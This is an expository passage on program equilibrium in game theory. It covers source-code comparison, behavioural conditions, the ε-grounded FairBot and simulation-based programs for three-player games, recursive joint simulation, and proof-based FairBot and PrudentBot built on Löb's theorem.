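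The method also works in some games that have no ordinary equilibrium. In one such game, two players each name a whole number, and the higher number wins $100. If the numbers are equal, they split the money. This game has no ordinary equilibrium because each player always wants to name a larger number than the other. In Fortnow's solution, both programs answer 1 if their source code is as agreed. If one program's code differs, the other program runs it and adds 1 to its answer. Both players get almost $50, and neither gains by deviating.

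Allowing more powerful programs doesn't remove the fragility, because a harmless rewrite still counts as a deviation. Fortnow's results also cover only two players, and he leaves open the case of more players.

### Conditions on behaviour instead of text

Van der Hoek and colleagues replace text comparison with conditions on what the players do. Ideally, a program would cooperate with any program that behaves the same way it does, however that program is written, but no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave alike. They therefore use a much simpler language, in which a program is a branching plan and each branch has one of these conditions. They draw on model checking, a standard technique for verifying that a system has a given property, to test the conditions.

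In this language, "cooperate if she cooperates" and "cooperate unless she defects" have the same effect, so the exact wording no longer matters. But the conditions can be circular. Van der Hoek and colleagues call an outcome coherent if every player's action agrees with the conditions in her program. As with the conditional strategies discussed at the start, there may be several coherent outcomes or none.

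More players create more possibilities. Suppose that in the three-player prisoner's dilemma, players 1 and 2 each cooperate if and only if a majority of the group does, herself included, while player 3 cooperates if and only if everyone does. Three outcomes are coherent:

| Coherent outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Only player 3 defects | 2 | 2 | 4 |
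| Everyone defects | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The conditions don't determine which of these outcomes the players get. Coherence doesn't depend on payoffs, so it can't rule out the outcome in which player 3 exploits the other two. Even checking whether a set of programs has any coherent outcome is computationally hard (NP-complete).

Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that there is exactly one coherent outcome if the conditions contain no circles, as when player 3's choice depends on player 2's and player 2's depends on player 1's. This result doesn't help players who want full cooperation in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In the example, nobody's choice depends on player 3's, so she can defect without changing what the others do, and she gets 4 instead of 3. Every player is deterred from defecting only if each player's action affects somebody else's. In a finite group, following these dependencies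 from one player to the next eventually leads back to a player already on the path, so the conditions contain a circle.

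## Programs that run each other, and why a third player breaks the simplest one

A program can also find out what another program will do by running it. In the two-player prisoner's dilemma, the simplest program of this kind runs the opponent's program, with itself as the opponent, and copies the result. If only one player submits it, the other player gets 2 if her program cooperates and 1 if it defects, so she does better to cooperate. But if both players submit it, each program runs the other, which runs the first one again, and neither ever produces an action.

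### Stopping at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, breaks this circle with a biased coin. His program, which later papers call the ε-grounded FairBot, has two lines:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this one as its opponent, and copy its action.

Suppose both players submit it with ε = 0.1. One time in ten, player 1's program cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs player 2's program, which likewise either cooperates or runs player 1's program again. The chain has a 10% chance of stopping at each step, so it ends with probability 1, after (1 − ε)/ε = 9 runs on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the action of the one it ran, so player 1 cooperates. Player 2's program starts a separate chain, which also ends in cooperation. Both players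 therefore always cooperate, even though their programs randomize independently.

Now suppose that player 1 submits a program that defects with probability *q* against player 2's. Player 2's program then defects with probability (1 − ε)*q*. With the two-player payoffs given at the start, defecting gains a player 1 unit and the other's defection costs her 2, so her expected gain is

$$q - 2(1-\epsilon)\,q,$$

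which is positive only if ε is above 1/2. Player 1's program can't avoid punishment by behaving well during the test and badly in the real game, because it receives the same input both times. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, uses payoffs under which the other's defection costs 3, and there the pair is in equilibrium for any ε up to 2/3.

This equilibrium is much less fragile than one that requires exact copies. An extra space in the code makes no difference, and the players don't have to use the same ε. One of them can set it to zero, as long as the other doesn't. The program also works against programs that nobody can interpret, such as large neural networks, because it only has to run them.

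Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat. Cooperating without looking corresponds to the first round, and copying the result of a run corresponds to copying the opponent's last move. The probability of going on to another run, 1 − ε, corresponds to the discount factor δ. With the payoffs used here, tit for tat deters defection in the repeated two-player game if δ is at least 1/2, that is, if ε is at most 1/2. The program also shares tit for tat's weakness, since a player who always defects exploits tit for tat once, in the first round, and exploits the program with probability ε.

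The same method turns any strategy into a program if the strategy depends only on the opponent's last move. It doesn't work for grim trigger, which depends on all earlier rounds and would need more than one run.

A small ε makes the threat stronger but the chain longer. At ε = 0.001 the programs run each other about 1,000 times on average and end up with the cooperation they started from. Filan (2026), in the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, calls this a little wasteful, and Oesterheld replies that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip most of the runs. Long chains are also a risk if the other program has a time limit. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, a program that runs its opponent for at most one second and defects if it has no answer by then. Two programs designed to cooperate can therefore fail to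 do so just because one of them is slow.

### When there are two programs to run

A seemingly natural program for a three-player game runs both of the other players' programs, cooperates if both cooperate, and otherwise punishes. If all three players use it, each call leads to 2(1 − ε) further calls on average. At ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so although some branches stop at each level, the average number of calls grows to 1.8² = 3.24 at the second level and about 357 at the tenth.

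Cooper and colleagues work out how likely the process is to end at all. Let *f*(*t*) be the probability that a program finishes with its runs nested at most *t* levels deep. It finishes without running anything with probability ε, so *f*(0) = ε. Otherwise it starts two runs, and both have to finish within *t* − 1 levels. They use separate coin tosses, so

$$f(t) = \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\,f(t-1)^2.$$

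Suppose that *f*(*t* − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε). Then

$$f(t) \;\le\; \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{\epsilon^2}{(1-\epsilon)^2} \;=\; \epsilon + \frac{\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon} \;=\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

So if the bound holds at one level, it holds at the next. It holds at level 0, since ε is less than ε/(1 − ε), and therefore it holds at every level. The program's chance of ever finishing is at most ε/(1 − ε), which is below 1 whenever ε is below 1/2.

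At ε = 0.1 the bound is 1/9. The next table compares this with the two-player case, where the program starts only one run.

| Levels of nested runs allowed | Chance of finishing, one program to run | Chance of finishing, two programs to run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 11.07% |
| 3 | 34.4% | 11.10% |
| 10 | 68.6% | 11.11% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 11.11% |

When each program has two others to run, nearly all the programs that ever finish do so immediately, because their own coin toss lets them skip running the others. The game needs an action from all three players. Each program finishes with probability 1/9, and the programs toss separate coins, so all three finish with probability (1/9)³, or about once in 729 games. If a program that never finishes counted as defecting, each player would defect eight times out of nine, even though all three submitted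 programs meant to cooperate.

Raising ε to 1/2 or more would make the programs finish, but it would also weaken the threat. In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects gains 1 unit and loses 1 for each of the others who defects in response, which each does with probability 1 − ε. Her expected loss is 2(1 − ε), which is at least as large as her gain only if ε is at most 1/2. So the programs both finish and deter defection only at ε = 1/2, where they finish with probability 1 but take infinitely long on average. In the transfer game no value of ε achieves both, because at ε = 1/2 the expected punishment is at most 3 of the full 6 units, and defecting gains 5.

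Cooper and colleagues show that there is a chance that the process never ends whenever each program starts more than one run on average, not just when it starts two. If each starts exactly one on average, the expected running time is still infinite. Programs of this kind must therefore average fewer than one run each to keep the expected running time finite.

### Running one of the others at random

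In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, it is enough for each program to run fewer than one other program on average. Each program cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise picks one of the other two players at random, runs that player's program and copies its action. Because each program runs at most one other, the runs form a single chain and finish as quickly as in the two-player game. If all three players submit this program, they all cooperate.

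Suppose instead that player 1 submits a program that defects with probability *q*. Players 2 and 3 are in the same position, so both defect with the same probability, *p*. Player 2's program runs player 1's with probability (1 − ε)/2, and that run ends in defection with probability *q*. It runs player 3's with probability (1 − ε)/2 as well, and that one ends in defection with probability *p*. So

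$$p = \frac{1-\epsilon}{2}\,q + \frac{1-\epsilon}{2}\,p, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p = \frac{1-\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}\,q.$$

Player 1 gains *q* units from defecting and loses *p* for each of the other two, so her net gain is

$$q - 2\,\frac{1-\epsilon}{1+\epsilon}\,q.$$

This is zero or less if 2(1 − ε) is at least 1 + ε, which means that ε must be at most 1/3.

At ε = 0.1, the others defect 9/11 as often as player 1 does. If she always defects, she gets about 2.36 instead of 3, and each of the others gets 2. So the punishment lowers her payoff, but she still gets more than the players who punish her, as she would in the repeated game.

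A program that copies one of the other players at random cooperates with probability equal to the share of them who cooperate, just as proportional tit for tat does in the repeated game. That strategy required a discount factor of at least 2/3, and the same bound applies here to 1 − ε.

The programs could also run each other in a circle, with player 1's running player 2's, player 2's running player 3's, and player 3's running player 1's. If player 1 always defects, player 3 defects with probability 1 − ε and player 2, who copies player 3, with probability (1 − ε)². Together these outweigh player 1's gain if ε is at most about 0.38, so the circle works with a slightly larger ε than random choice does. But it needs more coordination, because if players 2 and 3 ran only each other's programs, both would always cooperate, and player 1 could defect without being punished.

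Either arrangement works because no program in this game needs to check who defected first. Player 2's program can copy a defection by player 3's program without checking whether player 3's program was copying player 1's.

### Why this fails in the transfer game

In the transfer game, player 1 needs to know who deviated. If her program runs player 2's and gets a defection, player 2 may have deviated, or player 2's program may have run player 3's and responded to a defection there. In the second case, P2 would reward player 3 for deviating.

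The problem would disappear if only player 1's program ran the others. Players 2 and 3 could submit programs that cooperate without running any other program, and player 1's program could run both without starting a chain. But her transfer alone can't deter a defector, so players 2 and 3 also have to punish each other, and to do that their programs have to run each other.

Cooper and colleagues prove that no way of dividing up the runs solves this. In outline, suppose player 1's program runs player 2's with probability *a* and player 3's with probability *b*, where *a* + *b* is less than 1. Player 1 has nothing to gain by deviating, so the programs of players 2 and 3 run only each other. Player 3's program runs player 2's with probability *c* and copies any defection.

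If player 2 always defects, player 3 defects with probability *c*. Player 1's program finds player 2 defecting with probability *a* and player 3 defecting with probability *bc*. Player 1 has four possible policies. When a run ends in defection, she could always take from player 2 or always from player 3, but then one of them could defect without losing a transfer, and the other would lose at most 3 units by defecting alone. Choosing at random whom to take from wouldn't help either, because P2 and P3 cancel each other out. The remaining policies are to take from the player whose program defected in the run or from the other one.

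Suppose she takes from the player whose program defected. Player 2 then loses 3*c* units through player 3's defection, loses 3*a* through P2 and gets 3*bc* back through P3. To deter her, these have to come to at least 5:

$$3c + 3a - 3bc \;\ge\; 5.$$

Since *c* is less than 1, the left side is less than 3 + 3(*a* − *b*), so *a* must exceed *b* by more than 2/3, which means player 1's program must run player 2's far more often than player 3's. But the same calculation for a defection by player 3 requires *b* to exceed *a* by more than 2/3, and these can't both be true. If player 1 takes from the other player instead, the same argument holds with *a* and *b* swapped.

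The next table shows the result at ε = 0.1, when players 2 and 3 run each other's programs nine times out of ten. Full cooperation would give each of them 6.

| Whom player 1's program runs | Whom it takes from after a defection | Player 2's payoff if she always defects | Player 3's payoff if she always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each equally often | The player it ran | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Each equally often | The other one | 8.4 | 8.4 |
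| Only player 2 | The player it ran | 5.6 | 10.7 |
| Only player 3 | The other one | 5.9 | 11.0 |

When player 1's program runs the other two players' programs equally often, it takes from the innocent player almost as often as from the defector. A smaller ε doesn't help, because the transfers then cancel out even more closely, and a defector still ends up with about 8. If player 1's program runs only player 2's program, it deters player 2, but player 3 can defect, wait for player 2 to punish her, and collect the transfer that player 1 makes in response.

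Player 1 might try to find out who started the defection by changing the test. Her program could run player 2's program with an unconditional cooperator in place of player 3, so that player 2 has nobody to punish. If player 2's program still defects, it must have started the defection. This test would also be quick, since an unconditional cooperator never runs other programs.

*A failed solution to open-source game theory* tries a two-player version of this idea and finds that a program can cheat it. The program being tested can read its opponents' code, so it can recognise an opponent that ignores everyone, cooperate with it, and defect against the real players. Patching any one trick doesn't help, because the program can still tell the test from the game.

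To identify the deviator reliably, player 1's program has to run the real programs of both other players and see what each did before the other could react. Cooper and colleagues make this possible by controlling the random numbers the simulated programs receive, so that all the runs stop together.

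## Simulating a repeated game inside a single game

If a program tosses fresh coins each time another program runs it, nobody can control how long the run will take. Cooper and colleagues therefore make the random numbers part of the program's input. Each program receives the others' source code and a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and a program that runs another one chooses which sequence to pass on. This lets the programs act out a repeated game in which only the last round is real. Each program works as follows:

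1. Count the numbers in the sequence that come before the first one below ε. Call this count *T*.
2. If *T* is 0, make the opening move of some strategy for the repeated game.
3. Otherwise, run all the programs, including this one, on the sequence without its first *T* numbers. Then run them all on the sequence without its first *T* − 1 numbers, and so on, until only the first number is missing.
4. Treat the results as rounds 1 to *T* of a repeated game, and make the move that the strategy prescribes for the next round.

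### A run with three earlier rounds

Suppose three players submit such programs with ε = 0.1, and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, 0.57. The first number below 0.1 is the fourth, so *T* is 3.

| Round | Sequence the programs receive | Earlier rounds they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04, 0.57, … | None |
| 2 | 0.81, 0.04, 0.57, … | 1 |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, 0.57, … | 1 and 2 |
| 4 (real) | 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, 0.57, … | 1, 2 and 3 |

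Player 1's program first runs all three programs on the sequence that begins with 0.04. Since that number is below 0.1, each program makes its opening move without running anything. Player 1's program then runs all three on the sequence that begins with 0.81. Each program now has one earlier round to respond to, so it runs the three programs from 0.04 itself and responds to their moves. The third round works the same way, and player 1's program then chooses its real action in response to all three rounds.

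The process has to end because every run receives a sequence with a smaller *T* than the program that started it did. With *T* = 3, the runs can be at most three levels deep. *T* is finite with probability 1 and averages 9 at ε = 0.1. The programs still finish if the players choose different values of ε. They also finish against many other kinds of programs, such as one that runs each of the others once on the sequence it received.

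However, the programs repeat a lot of work. Round 1 is part of the history of every later round, so the programs in those rounds all run it again. In the example, player 1's program starts 63 runs, counting runs inside other runs, but only nine of them are distinct (three programs in each of three rounds). In general it starts 4^*T* − 1 runs, which is more than a million if *T* is 10. At ε = 0.1, each value of *T* is only 10% less likely than the one before it but requires about four times as many runs, so the expected running time is infinite.

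To avoid this, the program can store each run's result and look it up when it is needed again, a technique called memoization. It then needs only 3*T* runs, or 27 on average at ε = 0.1. Cooper and colleagues prove that with stored results the expected running time is finite, and that it grows only polynomially in 1/ε as long as the strategy is quick to compute.

### When the programs share their random numbers

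Suppose first that all three programs receive the same sequence. They are then always in the same round and respond to the same history. A program's input doesn't show whether its action will be real, because a random sequence without its first few numbers looks like any other random sequence. Given this input, the probability that another round will follow is always 1 − ε.

This is equivalent to playing a repeated game with discount factor 1 − ε. Here only the last round determines the payoffs, but round *t* is last with probability ε(1 − ε)^(*t* − 1), which is the weight that discounting would give it.

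This equivalence lets Cooper and colleagues extend the folk theorem to a game played once. If all the players use the same ε and it is small enough, their programs can sustain any payoffs that some joint random choice yields and that give each player more than her minimax value. The programs can follow any repeated-game strategy, even one that depends on the whole history, like grim trigger. They can also take turns. In the Battle of the Sexes, both programs could choose *a* in odd-numbered rounds and *b* in even-numbered ones, which gives each player an average close to 1.5.

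In the transfer game, the programs can use the version of grim trigger described earlier, in which player 1 takes from whoever defected first. If player 2's program always defects, she gets 11 when the real round is the first, which has probability ε, and 5 otherwise. Her average is 5 + 6ε, which is less than 6 if ε is below 1/6. This is the same threshold as in the repeated game, where the discount factor had to be at least 5/6.

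Each program also has a private sequence of random numbers. Punishers need these when they have to be unpredictable, as in three-person matching pennies. But if player 2's program uses its private numbers to decide whether to defect, it might defect in round 2 when player 1's program runs it and cooperate in the same round when player 3's program runs it. Player 1's and player 3's programs would then have conflicting histories of the simulated game.

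Cooper and colleagues prevent this by screening off private randomness. If a program reads its private random numbers while another program is running it, the run returns a special symbol instead of an action. All the programs then see the same symbol, and their strategies treat it as a deviation and punish it. The test is whether the program reads its private numbers, because no general method can determine whether its action really depends on them. Once a punishment has begun, the punishers may use private numbers themselves. Their moves then also appear as symbols, but the history already shows who deviated first.

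### When each program has its own random numbers

If the programs don't share a sequence of random numbers, each can still pass shortened copies of its own sequence to the programs it runs. The runs still end, and each program still sees a consistent history. But player 1's real program may be in round 4 while player 2's is in round 15, and they respond to histories generated from different random numbers.

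Each program still chooses each action with the same probability as before, but the programs' actions are now independent of one another. This doesn't affect expected payoffs if the game is additively separable, meaning that every player's payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on one player's action. For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that doesn't require shared randomness. It covers all payoffs that independent strategies can yield and that give each player more than her minimax value.

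Both running games are additively separable. Suppose that in the transfer game, player 2 submits a program that defects with probability *q*, which gains her 5*q* units on average. Each of the other two programs has at least one earlier round to look at with probability 1 − ε. In the most recent of these rounds, player 2's program defects with probability *q*, just as it does in the real game. So each of the others finds a defection with probability at least *q*(1 − ε), and each then takes 3 units from her. Her net gain is at most

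$$5q - (3+3)\,q\,(1-\epsilon),$$

which is negative if ε is below 1/6. At ε = 0.1, a player who always defects gets 5.6 instead of 6. When each program ran at most one other on average, player 1's program could not reliably tell who had started a defection. Now it can, because player 2 defects in round 1 and player 3 responds only in round 2.

In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives a gain of *q* and a loss of at least 2*q*(1 − ε), so cooperation holds for any ε up to 1/2. Copying one of the other players at random required ε to be at most 1/3.

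These programs also improve on the simpler ones in two-player games. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6. Player 2 then either takes $4 and returns $2, or takes $2 and returns $4. The players want to split the money about equally on average, with player 1 always sending it and player 2 taking the larger share half the time. A program given only player 2's last move can't determine whether the agreement allowed her to take the larger share. With a numbered history, player 2 can take the larger share only in even-numbered rounds, and player 1 can respond if she takes it in an odd-numbered one. At ε = 0.1, player 2 averages about $2.95 if she keeps to this agreement and about $2.11 if she always takes the larger share.

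### Three pirates and two lawyers

The folk theorem without shared randomness doesn't extend to all games. Cooper and colleagues show this with a game in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces to divide. Each can cooperate, defect by running off with the gold, or hire a lawyer.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If anyone defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each (or the only defector gets 14), and everyone else gets 0.
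- If two or more hire a lawyer, the lawyers enforce an equal split and everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.
- A single lawyer has no effect on a defector. If nobody defects, the pirate who hired the lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.

Pirate 1 is hard to punish. If she defects, pirates 2 and 3 can reduce her payoff only by both hiring lawyers.

| Pirate 1 | Pirates 2 and 3 | Pirate 1 gets | Pirate 2 gets | Pirate 3 gets |
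|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | Both cooperate | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | One hires a lawyer, one cooperates | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Defects | Both defect | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Defects | Both hire lawyers | 9 | 9 | 9 |

With shared randomness, the pirates can sustain full cooperation. Their programs cooperate until someone doesn't, and hire lawyers from then on. A pirate who always defects gets 14 with probability ε and 9 otherwise, an average of at most 10 if ε is at most 1/5. Deviating later doesn't help her either.

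Without shared randomness, pirate 1 can defeat these programs by defecting with probability 3/4. Her program finds the first number below ε and defects if the number right after it is less than 3/4. In the earlier example, these two numbers are 0.04 and 0.57. All the shortened sequences still contain 0.04 followed by 0.57, so her program defects in every round. If the second number had been 0.9, it would have cooperated in every round. She therefore defects in either every round of a history or none, and a quarter of histories contain no defection, however long they are.

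The three pirates have separate sequences, so pirate 2's program may see constant defection while pirate 3's sees constant cooperation, and neither reveals what pirate 1 will really do. If the other two programs hire lawyers whenever they see a defection, both do so with probability of at most 9/16. Pirate 1 then gets at least

$$\tfrac{9}{16}\times 9 + \tfrac{7}{16}\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\times 14 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 10\right) = 10.75.$$

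They could instead respond by defecting, hoping that she will be cooperating at the time and get 0. The next table shows her payoff if she defects with different probabilities and ε is close to 0.

| Pirate 1's chance of defecting | Payoff if the others hire lawyers | Payoff if the others defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 3/4 | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 1 | 9 | 14 |

Lawyers keep a pirate's payoff below 10 if she always defects, and defecting against her does the same if she defects half the time. If she defects with probability 3/4, neither punishment keeps her payoff below 10, and Cooper and colleagues show that mixing the two doesn't help.

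More generally, a player who deviates with probability *q* can always arrange for each of the others to notice with probability at most *q*, independently of one another. Cooper and colleagues prove that, apart from borderline cases, this is the only obstacle to sustaining an agreement. Their programs can sustain one if the other players have a punishment that makes such a deviation unprofitable for every *q*.

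### Running the same program twice

The pirates' programs fail because a single history shows too little about how a deviator behaves, but a program could look at more than one. Cooper and colleagues give another trust game, in which this works. Player 1 can again keep $3 or send it to player 2, which doubles it to $6, but now player 2 can keep all $6.

| | Player 2 is greedy | Player 2 is fair |
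|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps the money | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 sends it | 0, 6 | 4, 2 |

Suppose the players agree that player 1 will send the money and player 2 will be fair. If player 2 is instead greedy with probability *q*, and player 1's program notices this with the same probability and keeps the money, player 2 averages

$$(1-q)(2+4q).$$

This is more than 2 for any *q* between 0 and 1/2, and peaks at 2.25 when *q* is 1/4. The programs described so far therefore can't sustain the agreement.

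A simpler pair of programs can do this. Player 2's program is always fair and doesn't run player 1's program. Player 1's program runs player 2's program twice, with separate random numbers, and sends the money only if it was fair both times. If player 2 instead submits a program that is greedy with probability *q*, her average payoff is (1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*), which is below 2 for every *q* above 0 and about 1.69 when *q* is 1/4.

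Player 1's program can run player 2's program twice without starting an endless process because player 2's program doesn't run anything. It doesn't need to, because player 1 would only lose by keeping the money and so doesn't need to be deterred, whereas each of the pirates does.

### What no simulation can do without shared randomness

Cooper and colleagues prove that no cleverer program can help the pirates if it learns about the other programs only by running them and its opponents follow the same restriction. Without the restriction on opponents, a program could compare texts indirectly. It could run player 2's program against a decoy that cooperates only if player 2's text has some exact wording. If player 2's program copied the decoy's action, that action would reveal whether its text had that wording. The result also assumes that no program punishes another player by refusing to produce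 an action.

Every such program has a depth, the number of levels of nested runs it needs before it can act. The depth depends on the random numbers the program receives. A player can submit a program that keeps to the agreement when its depth is below some threshold and deviates otherwise. Another program can detect the deviation only if its own depth is greater than the threshold, because every run it starts has a smaller depth than its own.

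Suppose that three programs sustain full cooperation among the pirates. Let *t* be the greatest depth that pirate 1's program reaches or exceeds with probability at least 3/4, and suppose that she defects whenever it does. The argument then has three steps:

1. The others can't deter her by defecting, because she would still get at least 3/4 × 14 = 10.5. So they must hire lawyers, and both must do so at once.
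2. Even if pirate 3 always hires one, pirate 2 has to do so with probability at least 3/4 to keep her average down to 10. His program must therefore reach depth *t* + 1 with probability at least 3/4.
3. Pirate 2 could then defect whenever his program reaches depth *t* + 1. By the same reasoning, pirate 1's program must reach depth *t* + 2 with probability at least 3/4 to deter him. But *t* was the greatest depth for which this is true.

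No equilibrium of this kind exists, because each of the two programs would need to be deeper than the other. Programs that compare texts can sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness, because a program's text doesn't vary with its random numbers. Simulation is less fragile than text comparison, but it can't sustain every outcome that text comparison can.

### Which equilibria remain unknown

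Nobody has yet determined exactly which equilibria simulation can sustain without shared randomness. In two-player games, the impossibility result doesn't rule out outcomes that give each player more than her minimax value and are efficient in a slightly stronger sense than usual, but it is still unknown whether some program can always reach them. Cooper and colleagues sketch a more flexible program that runs the other programs several times in each early round, but they only conjecture what it could achieve.

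Such programs may also have to draw their round differently for each player. In another example, a government chooses between democracy and dictatorship while 99 citizens decide whether to pay their taxes. The government's program has to reach very great depths more often than the citizens' programs to deter them, but their programs have to reach moderate depths more often than the government's to deter it. This is impossible if every program stops with a fixed probability ε at each step, because the program with the smallest ε would reach both moderate and great depths more often than the others. The result leaves open whether other ways of choosing the depth would work.

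It is also unclear how robust an equilibrium of this kind should be. The programs treat opponents that behave alike the same way, but they may react strongly to small differences in behaviour. For example, if a program defects at random in 5% of rounds, programs that never forgive a defection would punish it 31% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 83% of the time at ε = 0.01. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld says that researchers haven't settled how much to punish such deviations, and that robustness is still an intuitive idea without a formal definition.

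Later work addresses different questions. In *Game Theory with Simulation*, Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues (2025) study games in which one player can simulate another who may randomise unpredictably. They find that it is NP-hard to determine whether simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. Duclaux and colleagues focus on programs that use proofs, partly because programs that simply run each other may never stop.

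### Sharing a random sequence or a simulator

The players could get shared randomness by all using the same public source of random numbers. They could also put a random string into each program and have the programs combine the strings, much as Fortnow's programs do.

But a string of limited length can produce only a limited number of sequences, so there is a largest possible *T*. A program that recognised this case could infer that its action was real and defect without being punished. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this impractical to exploit, but leave the question for future work.

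*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) had already used a shared signal to make programs stop together. With probability ε, the signal tells all the programs at a given depth to play the agreed strategies. Otherwise, each program runs all the others once and punishes anyone who departed from the agreement. According to Cooper and colleagues, each program in this setup can also observe the others' action probabilities. The pirate who defects with probability 3/4 couldn't hide this from either of the others, so one run of each program is enough.

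DiGiovanni and Clifton mainly study players with private information. In their example, one country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point, which the other country could then attack. A program can solve this by revealing the information only to a program committed to the agreed settlement. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such games, and their programs come as close as desired to its equilibria.

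In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) have a device run the simulation instead of the programs. Before acting, the players watch the device simulate all of them playing the game together. A single simulation would achieve nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because players who had watched it would know that they were real and could safely defect. So the simulated players also watch a simulation first, and so on. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device doesn't run a simulation and the players have to act immediately.

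A player who has just watched a series of simulations should think it 99% likely that she is in one too. Even if she cares only about the real world, she has a reason to cooperate, because the players one level up will see what she does. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game with a discount factor of 0.99, and that a folk theorem follows for any number of players. Cooper and colleagues describe their programs with shared randomness as roughly a decentralised version of this device.

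The device works only if players can't tell a simulation from reality, which is easy to arrange in some cases. Kovarik and colleagues imagine two donors who would each give more to a charity if the other did. The donors authorise a trusted third party to donate up to $100,000 for each of them, and each submits a program that turns a list of earlier simulated donations into a new donation. The programs receive only numbers, which don't show whether a donation is real. If the programs had to log in to their owners' bank accounts, the third party would need convincing copies of the banks' systems.

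A fixed limit on the number of simulations would also cause problems, since players who saw the maximum number would know they were real. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation would then unravel as it does in a repeated game with a known last round.

Like any folk theorem, this one also allows outcomes worse than those of the original game. Kovarik and colleagues expect this to matter little in practice, because people would use the device only if they all expected to gain. Everyone could gain in the three-player prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation gives each player 3 instead of 2. In the transfer game, however, at least one of players 2 and 3 gets 8 or more without the device and only 6 under full cooperation. That player would have no reason to agree to use the device, even though it could sustain full cooperation.

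## Programs that prove things about each other, and what they do with a free rider

Comparing source code fails if somebody adds a space, and running the other programs works only if the runs eventually stop. A program can avoid both problems by looking for a mathematical proof of what the others will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) presents programs of this kind for the two-player game. The programs are meant to be robust, meaning they can cooperate without having identical source code, and unexploitable, meaning they never cooperate with a program that defects against them.

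They call the simplest one FairBot:

> If there is a proof that the other program cooperates with this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers, so these axioms are enough to reason about what a program does. The idealised FairBot can always determine whether a proof exists, however long it is. If the axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when there is a proof that the other program will cooperate with it.

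### How two of them cooperate

When FairBot meets a copy of itself, it seems that both could cooperate because there is a proof that they do, or both could defect because there is no such proof. Conditional strategies such as "do whatever the other does" leave this kind of question open, but a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 settles it for FairBot.

□*x* means "there is a proof of *x*". Löb's theorem is that if the axioms prove □*x* → *x* (if there is a proof of *x*, then *x* is true), they also prove *x*. The standard argument uses a statement *L* that refers to itself: "If there is a proof of *L*, then *x*."

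1. Suppose there is a proof of *L*. Then there is also a proof that *L* has a proof, and the two together give a proof of *x*.
2. By assumption, a proof of *x* means that *x* is true. So if there is a proof of *L*, then *x* is true.
3. That is exactly what *L* states, so we have just proved *L*. There is therefore a proof of *L*, and *x* follows.

Suppose two people each write their own FairBot. Let *A* mean that the first FairBot cooperates and *B* that the second does. Their code guarantees that □*A* → *B* and □*B* → *A*. A proof that both cooperate would contain a proof of each, so both would cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both do cooperate.

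In *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues credit Vladimir Slepnev with first proving this in an unpublished 2012 draft. The two programs can be written in different programming languages and even use somewhat different axioms.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get more by defecting. LaVictoire and colleagues therefore propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against an unconditional defector. This second proof needs an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because no proof exists that the defector cooperates. But Peano arithmetic cannot prove that no such proof exists, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed to be impossible. With the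 extra axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

### Proofs of limited length

A real program has to stop searching at some point, so suppose that each program checks only proofs of up to *k* symbols. Critch (2016) proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which shows that two such programs cooperate if *k* is large enough. The proof that each program finds refers to itself once instead of spelling out every level of one program proving what the other proves, which would not fit within the limit. This is why *acausal normalcy*, a forum post, describes proofs as a way to reach agreement with much less computation than nested simulations.

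A search through all proofs of up to *k* symbols is finite but would still take far too long to carry out, so researchers reason about what these programs would do instead of running them.

### Three programs

In the three-player prisoner's dilemma, each program can cooperate if there is a proof that both of the others do. Let *x* stand for "all three cooperate". A proof of *x* would give each program a proof that the other two cooperate, so all three would cooperate. Thus □*x* → *x*, and by Löb's theorem all three cooperate and get 3 each.

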